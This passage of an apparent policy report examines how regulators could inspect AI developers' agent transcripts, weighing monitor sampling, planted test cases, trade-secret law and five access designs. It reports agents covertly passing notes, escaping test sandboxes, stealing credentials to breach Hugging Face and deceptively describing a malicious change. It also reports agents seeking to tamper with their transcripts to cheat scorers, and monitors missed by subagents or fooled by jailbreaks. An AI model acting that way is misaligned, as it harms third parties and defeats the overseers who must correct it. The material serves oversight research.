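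The tenth bad transcript is among the 998,991 that the monitor did not flag. Officials reading at random would have to read 95 percent of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to measure what a monitor misses when bad transcripts are this rare.

### How New Zealand chooses which hauls to watch

New Zealand's fishing cameras produce a more manageable amount of footage. Between July 2024 and June 2025 they recorded more than 37,000 fishing events, such as hauling a net, and government reviewers watched about 27 percent of the footage, according to Bock, whose organisation represents the industry. The reviewers concentrated on high-risk areas and trips involving protected species, and added random checks.

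The government reported a similar rate early in the rollout. By February 2024 its reviewers had watched about 2,100 of almost 6,500 events and referred 41 to compliance officers, according to Bolger. He expected reviews and referrals to fall as fishers' reporting changed.

If reviewers picked 27 percent of hauls purely at random, they would have a 27 percent chance of watching a haul on which a skipper hid a dolphin capture. If he hid captures on five hauls, they would have a 79 percent chance of watching at least one of them. Random review is therefore much better at catching repeated concealment than a single instance.

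Reviewers watch at least 5 percent of each fishing boat's footage, according to 1News' *Fears for NZ dolphins as commercial fishing vessels going unmonitored* (2024). At that minimum, they have a 5 percent chance of seeing a single hidden capture and a 23 percent chance of seeing at least one of five, although the article quotes the view that random, blind review makes the chances of something being seen "quite high".

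Officials can review more footage from risky areas without losing the benefits of random selection. For boats that fish for tuna with surface longlines, the Ministry for Primary Industries selects footage at random but reviews more of it where at-risk species are more likely to be caught. If reviewers watch half the hauls in a risky area and a tenth of those elsewhere, and find 10 birds in each place, they can estimate 20 birds in the risky area and 100 elsewhere because they know what share of the hauls they watched.

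That correction fails if reviewers mix in hauls they chose for other reasons. In the seabird project, Middleton and Abraham also had reviewers watch every haul on which a fisher had reported a bird. Their estimate of the fleet's total seabird captures excluded 44 of those hauls and 22 others that reviewers had watched for ad hoc reasons. Including them would have made captures look more common than they were. A regulator reading AI transcripts should likewise record why it chose each one.

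How much footage to review also depends on what the regulator is looking for. In its 2019 camera plan, Fisheries New Zealand intended to review every haul for protected species, including the rare Māui dolphin, but only about 10 percent of footage to check catch reports. Reviewing a tenth of the footage can give a good estimate of something as common as discarded fish, but would miss most dolphin deaths.

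Bolger forecast that the whole camera programme would cost 15.3 million New Zealand dollars a year, or about 60,000 for each of the 255 boats expected to carry cameras. Fisheries New Zealand's *Cost recovery proposals for on-board cameras* (2025) suggested that quota owners, who hold the rights to catch fish, pay for footage review from October 2026. Bolger also listed greater use of AI as a way to reduce the cost.

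### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Regulators of American securities markets collect records of nearly all orders and trades and use software to search them. Exchanges and brokers send these records to a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail, which lets regulators see trading across the whole market.

Trading records suit automated review because they have standard fields, such as time and price. A program can follow an order from one firm to another and flag a trader who repeatedly places large orders and cancels them. Transcripts are harder to search because two agents can break the same rule with different commands and describe it in different words.

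The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, estimated in 2016 that the database would cost $55.8 million a year to run. By 2025 the annual cost had passed $248 million, which Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life* attributes to growth in trading and message traffic. Spending cuts reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) puts cloud hosting alone at about $40 million for the first half of the year.

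Keeping old data was a large part of the expense. In March 2026 the SEC let the operator delete all data older than three years, and some kinds of records much sooner. Mondaq's *The CAT's New Diet* reports that these deletions produced the largest single saving, $23.5 million to $32 million a year. The SEC also let the operator drop an online search tool that regulators rarely used. An AI regulator that wanted a long archive would also pay for storage, even if nobody opened the files.

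### Following one customer without a name

The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that is suing to end the audit trail, says the system takes private financial data from everyone who buys or sells a share, without due process or permission from Congress. The group's *NCLA Demands SEC Shutter Its Illegal Investor Data Dragnet* (2026) quotes two SEC commissioners who compared the database to something from "a dystopian surveillance state".

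By then the SEC had reduced what it collects. In 2025 it exempted firms from reporting certain personal information, and in April 2026 the SEC (2026) said it had permanently ended the reporting of personally identifiable information.

Removing names did not end the dispute, because the database still gives each customer an anonymous number. The number lets officials see when the same person buys shares through one broker and places suspicious orders through another. Mondaq's *A Leaner CAT For 2026* reports that some firms wanted to abolish the number because they believed regulators should not be able to follow a customer across firms. Many others wanted to keep it, and the SEC kept it.

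On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail database from the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, and to pay for it with money from Congress. According to Katten's *Letting The CAT In* (2026), the SEC considers the database a necessary tool and would allow only authorised regulatory staff to use the data, for regulatory purposes.

An AI regulator would face the same choice over customers' conversations. Giving each customer an anonymous number would help officials notice a person who spreads a dangerous project over many innocent-looking chats, but it would also let them build a detailed picture of any customer's life. Privacy matters less for a developer's own agents, and linking their records can be essential. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on tracing messages between agents to work out what had happened.

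### What $400,000 of AI reading bought

Wijk and colleagues had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process), so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

That is about $300 per transcript. At that rate, reading a million transcripts a day would cost about $300 million a day, more than the Consolidated Audit Trail cost in all of 2025. Ordinary transcripts would cost much less to read, because these were exceptionally long and the investigators ran many analyses on them. Even so, a regulator could afford to read only a small selection this closely.

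The investigators called their AI agents "often-unreliable". One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check and often did not highlight the most important findings.

Some of the errors were errors of judgement. During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second AI agent review the summary, and it suggested that the summary might have *overstated* the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

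The results also depended on how the investigators defined what they were looking for. Their main search found that at least 20 percent of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches used looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of cheating the scorer, and found around 50 percent. An official who receives such a percentage from a developer needs to see the search instructions that produced it.

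Wijk and colleagues thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But people could not have done a similar investigation in six days. Better instructions improved the AI agents' work somewhat.

### Reading a developer's records with its own model

The AI agents that analysed the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have detected it. They also worried that reading about agents working together might make the model more likely to side with those agents.

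They depended on OpenAI in practical ways too. Its filters against hacking content interfered with the analysis until the company provided access without them. OpenAI also raised the speed limit on the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A regulator in a dispute with a developer could not count on such help unless the law required it.

Regulators still have good reasons to use a developer's tools. Its monitors already run on the transcripts, so the records don't have to leave the company, and its staff know what normal activity looks like. Its newest model may also be the best one available for reviewing the transcripts. A regulator that refused to use any of these would miss things the company could easily have found.

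A regulator can rely on the developer's monitor to find suspicious transcripts, because an official can read each flagged one and judge it herself. Relying on the same monitor as evidence that the unflagged transcripts are harmless is much riskier. The developer can change the monitor's threshold at any time, so an official who sees fewer flags can't tell whether the agents' behaviour improved or the monitor got worse.

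### Planted cases and a second model

Planted test cases can show whether the monitor got worse. The regulator writes transcripts that contain misconduct, perhaps by altering real ones, and mixes them in with the transcripts the monitor reviews. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 planted transcripts, it catches about 90 percent of that kind of misconduct, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. If the regulator plants 300 and the monitor flags them all, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1 percent.

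The test works only if neither the developer nor the monitor can recognise the planted cases. This is hard to ensure when the developer runs the system, because a fake transcript may have no matching entries in the server logs. The regulator could limit who knows about the test and repeat it whenever the developer changes the monitor. The regulator should also give an outsider a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of planted cases beforehand, so that nobody can later claim a real incident was a test.

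Planted cases test detection of only the kinds of misconduct the regulator thought to include. For example, a regulator that had not thought of agents exchanging messages through a store of software packages, as they did before the Hugging Face attack, would not have planted a case of it.

A second model can catch some of what the developer's monitor misses. Suppose it has the same error rates as the monitor and makes its mistakes independently. On the day with 10 bad transcripts, officials could combine the two models' results in different ways.

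| What reviewers read | Bad transcripts caught, on average | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flags from one monitor | 9 of 10 | about 1,000 |
| Transcripts that both monitors flag | 8.1 of 10 | about 1 |
| Transcripts that either monitor flags | 9.9 of 10 | about 2,000 |

Reading only the transcripts that both monitors flag would cut the work from 21 reviewers to less than two hours for one person, but would miss nearly two bad transcripts. Reading every transcript that either monitor flags would take 42 reviewers.

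Two real models would not be fully independent, because developers train them on much of the same text. The regulator should therefore choose a model from another developer, or run a freely available one on its own machines. Even a weaker model could be useful if it makes different mistakes.

Officials can also use the overlap between two monitors to estimate how many bad transcripts both missed. Suppose that over several days the first finds 90 bad transcripts and the second finds 80, with 72 in common. The second found 72 of the first's 90, or 80 percent. If it also found 80 percent of all the bad transcripts, there must be 100 in total. The monitors found 98 between them, leaving about two that neither found.

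This estimate is too low if both monitors miss the same kind of bad transcript. If there were another 50 bad transcripts of a kind that neither monitor detected, the overlap would still be 72 and the estimate would still be 100. People reading a random sample could find one of those 50, but if the 50 were among a million transcripts, reading 3,000 would take 500 hours and give them a 14 percent chance of seeing even one.

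## Trade secrets and what disclosure to a regulator puts at risk

Any set of transcripts a regulator selects will include some information the developer does not want competitors to learn. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A drink recipe or a method for training a model can be a trade secret. A company can show a secret to someone who has a duty to keep it confidential, such as an employee or an official, without losing it. The company loses the secret if the information becomes generally known, and no court can reverse that.

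### Who learns the secret

Suppose a developer has found a way to train agents at half the usual cost, and an expert could work out the method from the developer's transcripts. Four things could happen once a regulator has access to those transcripts.

| Event | What it means for the developer | How the law treats it |
|---|---|---|
| An official sees the method | One more person knows it | Allows it if the official has a right to inspect, and forbids her to pass it on |
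| The state keeps a copy | The secret also depends on the state's security | Allows it, sometimes with rules on storage and deletion |
| The public obtains it | The secret is gone | Usually exempts trade secrets from public-records requests, and may require the state to pay compensation |
| A rival obtains it | The cost advantage shrinks or disappears | Lets the developer sue a rival that got the method improperly |

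The law mostly permits the first two events and guards against the last two. But a copy held by the state can still leak. In 2016, hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and traded on company results before they were published. Litigants can also obtain an outsider's records. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of Capital One, a bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

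### When publication takes property

Pesticide makers must give the US Environmental Protection Agency test data before they can sell a product. Monsanto, which said it had spent more than $23 million on such tests, sued after Congress let the agency publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay if it destroys the secret.

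Whether the government had to pay Monsanto depended on what the law guaranteed when the company submitted its data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the agency could not publish data that companies had marked as trade secrets. Monsanto had reasonably relied on that guarantee, so publishing this data would be a taking. After 1978, the law specified what the agency could publish and share. Monsanto still submitted data in return for permission to sell its products, so publishing that data was not a taking. The Court also found no taking for data submitted before October 1972, because the law then gave no clear guarantee of confidentiality.

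Monsanto objected to the publication of its data and to rivals benefiting from it. It did not claim that government scientists took its property by reading the data to assess Monsanto's pesticides. The ruling is therefore little obstacle to an official who reads transcripts in confidence, but a larger one to a legislature that promises developers confidentiality and later withdraws the promise.

A legislature could announce from the start that it will publish the records, as Congress did in 1978. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court described the Monsanto ruling as one about companies that accept conditions in exchange for a valuable government benefit, permission to sell dangerous chemicals. A developer that uses a model only internally isn't asking for permission. A law allowing the government to publish records of such a model would therefore be harder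 to defend than one that let officials inspect them confidentially.

### Public-records requests

A regulator's copy is normally a government record, so journalists and competitors can ask for it. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For many years, when companies had been required to submit commercial information, courts generally let agencies withhold it only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm.

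The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much money individual shops received through the food stamp programme. The Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

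An AI developer's transcripts would probably meet this standard if the regulator promised to keep them private. A 2016 amendment may help people requesting records, because it lets agencies withhold information only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. Lower courts have disagreed about how much this requirement adds for commercial information. States have their own public-records laws, and California has exempted SB 53's incident reports from its own.

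A disclosure exemption could limit the public's access to footage from cameras on New Zealand fishing boats. The government holds the footage, so people can request it under the Official Information Act, although officials may refuse on grounds such as privacy. WWF-New Zealand's *Demand more cameras on fishing boats* says the government has proposed restricting this access as part of changes to the Fisheries Act. Footage can show a crew's whole working day and where a skipper finds fish, so crews might cooperate more willingly if they knew it would never be made public.

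However, the evidence that cooperation requires secrecy is weak. The cameras are compulsory, and the increases in reported captures came while people could still request footage. WWF-New Zealand credits the camera data with helping to win stricter seabird protection rules. Campaigners could argue for such rules using published totals, so keeping the video confidential would not end public scrutiny. But it would prevent anyone outside the government from checking the reviewers' counts or finding out whether officials had ignored an offence.

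### Officials who leak

Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and must be removed from their job. The Act does not cover state officials in California or New York, so a state inspection law would need its own penalty. The Act also gives the company no right to sue the official, and it does little to stop former officials from using what they remember in their next job.

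Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

These rules reduce the risk of the government holding a copy of company records, but they also restrict investigations. A developer could argue that a request for a full week of transcripts goes beyond what is strictly necessary. An official who deletes records as required may want them three years later, when a similar incident makes an old pattern look important. Article 78 sets no punishment for an official who breaks it, so any penalty would have to come from staff rules or other laws.

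### xAI's challenge to California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is fighting a California law that requires publication. AB 2013 makes developers post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there was and how the developer cleaned it.

xAI sued in December 2025. Mondaq's *XAI Challenges California's Training Data Transparency Act* reports its argument that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation by destroying its ability to exclude others from them. xAI also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak.

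On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on the First Amendment, but that was not enough to suspend the law.

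The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend California's AI disclosure law for now. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of the company's case. One of them asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

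Judge Bernal treated AB 2013 as a duty to inform the public directly, not to report to the government. A win for xAI would therefore not necessarily stop inspectors from reading transcripts in confidence. However, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' concern that a broad First Amendment ruling could undermine the transparency measures in SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law.

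The March ruling also suggests that a developer cannot protect a whole archive by calling it a trade secret. If a court demanded the same precision about transcripts, the developer would have to identify the passages that contain trade secrets and explain what makes those secrets valuable.

### What is secret in a transcript

A chain of thought may show how a developer has taught its model to check its work or divide a job among several agents. A rival with enough of this text could also train its own model on it. OpenAI has hidden its reasoning models' raw chains of thought from customers since 2024, partly for competitive reasons.

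Developers also want to protect their training environments, the practice tasks on which software scores an agent's attempts. A competitor that obtained thousands of these could use them directly. Charnock and colleagues cite Apollo Research's argument that sharing such material is a concern mainly when a company does so in bulk. An official could therefore read fifty randomly chosen environments without risking much of the collection's value. This check would be useful because an environment that rewards cheating can teach a model to cheat.

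Figures about scale can be sensitive too. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. In the public report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI removed some figures from a passage about the length of the transcripts. It also removed part of one agent's name, which Wijk and colleagues replaced with "[big]".

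The fourth kind of secret is what an unreleased model can do. A rival that learns of a new ability knows it is achievable and may work out how long it has to catch up. OpenAI removed some context about how the main model in the attack had been trained and used, which an official would want when judging whether other models might behave the same way. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap between valuable secrets and evidence of risk can lead to arguments and redactions.

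Some details are dangerous to publish even if no competitor wants them. Reuters reports that the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. Charnock and colleagues describe a comparable flaw that METR found at Anthropic. Changing one setting made an agent's activity appear to come from a different program, so the monitor skipped it. A company needs to keep such a flaw secret only until it has fixed it, but it may want to protect a training method for years.

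### Thirty excerpts

For intellectual-property reasons, OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only 30 raw excerpts from the chains of thought they had read. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100. In the public version, they paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets and used angle brackets where they were unsure what a passage meant.

So the limit applied only to what the public saw and did not restrict the investigators. Thirty short excerpts would be of little use for training a rival's model, so a somewhat higher limit would probably have done OpenAI little harm in that way. An expert might still have learned something about OpenAI's methods from the way the model reasons.

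Because of the limit, readers cannot tell whether a paraphrase makes an agent sound more deliberate than it was. This matters because the agents' reasoning was one of the main subjects of the inquiry. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. A regulator with access to the originals could have checked that the paraphrases and edits were fair without publishing any more of the material.

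### The autumn talks over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of those people said Anthropic's position in some of its talks seemed to have changed by 8 October.

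The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

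OpenAI did not follow that practice in the summer review of its monitoring, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Its later terms with Apollo are closer, since Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments.

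Anthropic's approval right is most worrying for a new evaluator, which has no reputation to rely on in a dispute and may need the company's permission to continue. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer decides what counts as confidential, such a clause could cover almost any finding.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected the report's conclusions, so readers would at least know when something important was missing.

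### Reading on the company's machines

The simplest way to protect trade secrets is to have the reviewer read the records at the developer's office. She leaves her phone outside and uses a company computer. Her account opens only the records within the scope of the review, and the system logs each file she reads. European Central Bank inspections work in a similar way. The inspected bank provides a lockable room and workstations, and inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems.

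Because the state keeps no copy of the transcripts, hackers cannot steal them from its servers and journalists cannot request them. The official's own notes may still be government records, so she should leave secret details out of them where she can.

The main drawback of having an inspector search records on the company's computer is that the company can see what she searches for. If she spends a morning on one team's transcripts, its managers could learn where the inquiry is heading before she interviews them. The company should therefore keep her search log from the people under review. She also depends on the company's software and computer, which the company might disable to obstruct her.

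### Source-code rooms

Patent courts have long experience of letting a company's opponents inspect its secrets. If one software company accuses another of infringement, its experts may need to read the other's source code. Under a model order used by the federal court in Northern California, the owner puts the code on a secured computer with no internet connection, usually at its lawyers' office. The other side's experts read it there, and the owner records who inspected it. The experts can ask for printouts of limited portions for use in court, but cannot take the files away.

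Companies planning a merger use similar "clean rooms", where selected people can study both sides' sensitive information but not remove it. The rest of each company learns only the conclusions. If the merger falls through, neither company has obtained the other's prices or customer list.

Such a room prevents bulk copying and keeps a rival's engineers away from the material. But AI transcripts take far too long to read on a screen with no other tools. A transcript of one million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were longer. The room would need search tools and an AI model to help with the reading.

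A reviewer who can only read code may also miss faults that appear when several systems run together. The Anthropic flaw depended on how one system labelled an agent's activity and how another used the label. Someone who could change the setting and watch the result had a much better chance of finding it.

### Screening what leaves

Even a careful reviewer leaves with at least her conclusions. Researchers who study medical records in secure facilities submit each table or chart to a checker before taking it out. The checker might refuse a table with a row that describes only three patients, because a reader could recognise them. An AI developer could similarly check a reviewer's report for passwords, customers' text and details of its training methods.

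Having a developer's employee check the findings first catches accidental disclosures, such as a screenshot with a secret in the corner. It also delays the findings and reveals them to the developer before the regulator's own managers see them. The employee has an obvious stake in whether the findings show that the monitoring failed, whereas someone checking medical tables usually has no stake in whether a drug worked.

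Charnock and colleagues also suggest that lawyers review an evaluator's notes or that a third party hold them in escrow. Escrow is better for an investigation because it preserves notes that the developer might want destroyed.

### Cooling-off periods

A reviewer who is searched on leaving can still take away what she remembers. A cooling-off period bars her from working for a competitor for some time after she has seen the records, and her knowledge may be out of date by the time it ends.

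Charnock and colleagues cite the US rule that bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. The rule is meant to stop examiners from going easy on a bank in the hope of a job there. An AI regulator would need a similar restriction on inspectors working for a developer they inspected, and another on working for its rivals, to protect the developer's trade secrets.

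Charnock and colleagues also point out that a developer's own staff may be able to move directly to a competitor, so a reviewer bound by a strict cooling-off period could pose less risk. Employees in California can move freely partly because the state generally voids contracts that stop people from changing jobs. A cooling-off period for reviewers there might therefore need to be set by statute to be enforceable.

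This protection restricts reviewers' careers. Few people have the necessary skills, and a year away from the industry could cost one of them a lot of money, so a regulator would have to pay more or recruit people with less experience. The proposed ban on working at two developers at once would make the shortage worse and stop a reviewer from noticing that two companies' monitors had the same weakness.

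### Seeing only the answer

Secure computation lets a reviewer answer a question without seeing the underlying data. Suppose officials want to know how often three developers' agents escaped from their test environments last month. The counts are 12, 5 and 20, and each developer treats its own as secret.

Each developer picks a random first part, then chooses a second part so that the two add up to its number once the hundreds are dropped. The first developer splits 12 into 70 and 42, which add up to 112. The second splits 5 into 31 and 74, and the third splits 20 into 88 and 32. One computer receives the first parts, adds them to get 189 and keeps 89. Another receives the second parts, adds them to get 148 and keeps 48. The officials add 89 and 48 to get 137, then drop the hundred to get 37, the correct total. Neither computer can work out any developer's number unless the two share what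 they received.

Computing on encrypted data works well for sums, but running a large AI model over millions of encrypted transcripts would be far too slow. It would be more practical for officials to send a program to the developer's machines and receive only the result. For example, OpenAI's search for transcripts that mentioned the agents' main message board found 1,196. An official using this method would have received that number and none of the text.

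She would also have had no way to notice that she had misunderstood the data. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Someone who could only ask for counts might have reported the number of messages about phase one and seen no sign of a mistake.

The developer could also run the program on an incomplete set of records. If the official already holds a fingerprint of the full log, the program can check the data against it before answering, which would show whether any records have been removed since the fingerprint was taken.

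Hiding the data doesn't always protect the secret either. Suppose a developer won't reveal how many tokens its longest transcript contains but will answer yes-or-no questions about it. An official could ask whether the number is above 32 million, then above 16 or 48 million depending on the answer, halving the range each time. Twenty-six answers are enough to identify any whole number up to about 67 million. The developer could prevent this by limiting the number of questions, but then an honest official who received a strange answer might have no questions left to find out why.

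## Ways to arrange access to AI developers' records

Governments could choose from at least five designs, which differ in what information leaves the developer, who keeps it and what allows someone to open it. An official who may only ask for counts can misread them, but giving the official every transcript also reveals any secrets the transcripts contain. The designs below cover only records of a developer's own internal agents, because the privacy objections to sharing customers' conversations are much stronger.

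### Five designs

The lightest design has an independent auditor check the kind of summary that California already requires. Every quarter, the developer sends the regulator an account of how it used its agents and what went wrong. The developer keeps the underlying records, and officials cannot open them. The auditor examines a sample of the records on a fixed schedule and tells the regulator whether the account is accurate. Illinois has taken a step in this direction with SB 315, which, according to Charnock and colleagues, requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance.

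With a sealed store, the developer keeps its internal transcripts, and the regulator routinely receives only the store's latest fingerprint. Officials may query the store on any day, even if they don't suspect a violation, though they would normally do so after an alert or a public report of an attack. The developer can take objections to a query to a judge, and an outside body logs every search.

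A seal cannot show that the archive is complete. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a partial remedy in which every change to a company's software would carry a signed record of the agent sessions that produced it, and an automatic gate would block any change without one. An official could then trace a change back to its transcripts and notice if one was missing. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that signing does not prevent deletion, and they report no results from using the system. They work for JFrog, which makes Artifactory, the software store that OpenAI's agents broke into before they attacked Hugging Face. The gate would probably not have covered those agents, because they were taking a test rather than changing OpenAI's software.

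A live feed gives the regulator alerts and counts, but no text from the transcripts. An alert might consist of a time, a severity, a category such as "unauthorised network access" and a reference number. The regulator would also receive hourly totals, such as how many runs started and how many of them a monitor covered. The regulator keeps this data, and its duty officers can open it at any time, but they would need a separate power to read the transcript behind an alert.

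The government could instead hold a full copy of the transcripts. The developer would send every transcript when the run ended, and authorised officials could open any of them without asking the developer or needing a specific reason. They could also run their own monitors on the whole collection.

Under the last design, the developer keeps the records and embedded evaluators can open them. The government receives nothing routinely, but the law requires the evaluators to alert a named government body if they find a serious danger, such as an agent that has broken out of its test environment, and to send enough evidence for officials to act.

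Only the sealed store and the full copy give officials direct access. In the other three designs, an auditor, a monitor or an evaluator decides what reaches them. In the last design, a government could get direct access by sending its own resident inspectors. Charnock and colleagues cite American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, is permanently present at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. A meat plant may not slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is there, which gives inspectors a lot of leverage because a plant that shuts them out has to stop work.

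### How they compare

| Design | Delay before officials can learn of a problem | Secrets exposed | Personal data exposed | Reviewer workload | Dependence on the company's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited periodic reports | Up to three months or more | Few to officials, more to the auditor | Little | Low for officials, moderate for the auditor | High between audits |
| Sealed store | Hours, if someone searches | What officials open | What officials open, mostly about staff | Set by the number of queries | Moderate, because the company decides what enters the store |
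| Feed of alerts and counts | Minutes | Few | Almost none | Moderate, but at all hours | High, because the company sets the monitors |
| Full government copy | Minutes to hours after a run ends | Nearly all that the transcripts contain | All that the transcripts contain | Very high | Low for stored text, but the company still makes the recording |
| Embedded evaluators | Days, if they notice | Many, to a few people | Some | High for the evaluators, low for officials | Moderate, because the company controls access |

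Designs that expose less information generally require more trust. METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 shows how relying on alerts could mislead a regulator. Anthropic's internal monitors were missing everything done by subagents, which are agents started by other agents. An official watching a feed of Anthropic's alerts would have seen nothing about subagents and might have concluded that they were behaving well. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed the bug less than 24 hours after METR found it. METR also found that basic jailbreaks, which are messages written to get around a model's instructions, reliably fooled the monitors, even when METR warned them about the attack.

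### Testing the designs on July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, three days after agents in OpenAI's hacking tests set up a message board. But OpenAI's technical report shows that its agents had first exchanged notes eight weeks earlier, and that its staff had seen several warning signs.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in Artifactory during training | |
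| 26 May | Had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory during a hacking test | A security alert led responders to the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it crashed | Responders found the break-in and took Artifactory offline |
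| 8 July | Started a second message board and reached the internet | OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests the day before |
| 10 July | Found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials and shared them | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| 19–20 July | | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, then linked it to the breach |

Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) dated the break-in to 9 July. According to OpenAI's later chronology, an agent got past the company's network controls that night, and agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers two days later.

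Suppose each design had been in force since April and had covered tests of unreleased models, which current laws may not.

Under the first design, a report on April to June might have reached the regulator on 1 July. It would have mentioned the message board only if staff had told the people writing it. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance, so the report would probably have left it out. An auditor reading the security team's own records could have found the 27 June alert, but probably not before the attack. The attack would have appeared in the next report, due on 1 October, 82 days after it began.

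The alert feed could have warned officials two weeks before the attack, but only if it included security alerts, because OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests. The security alert of 27 June would have reached the duty officer within minutes, and another would have followed on 5 July, six days before the attack. But OpenAI's on-call staff traced the first alert to the message board and still let the test continue. An official who knew less than they did would have had little reason to overrule them, unless a rule required the developer to stop any test in which an agent gained administrator rights.

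OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If that is right, and OpenAI had used those safeguards on these tests, the feed could have shown alerts from 8 July. Officials would have had to act fast, because the agents took only four hours to develop a cheat that worked across the hacking exercises, according to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators. A count of unmonitored runs might have been more useful, because it could have shown before anything went wrong that OpenAI was running hacking tests without its transcript monitors.

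A sealed store would have contained evidence from May onwards, but someone would have had to look for it. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and 1,200 of them eventually used the message board. If it ran 30,000, those 1,200 were 4 percent of the total, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 98 percent chance of including at least one of them. Officials would have had to sample the hacking tests specifically, since the 1,200 would be a tiny share of all the company's runs.

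The store would have been most useful on 16 July, after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Officials could have searched every developer's store for agents that had used other people's credentials on Hugging Face. Ordinary agents routinely download material from Hugging Face, so officials would have needed the times of the attack from Hugging Face to narrow the search. They might have identified OpenAI's agents that day or the next, three or four days before OpenAI did. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the breach until 20 July, when it asked for help revoking some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

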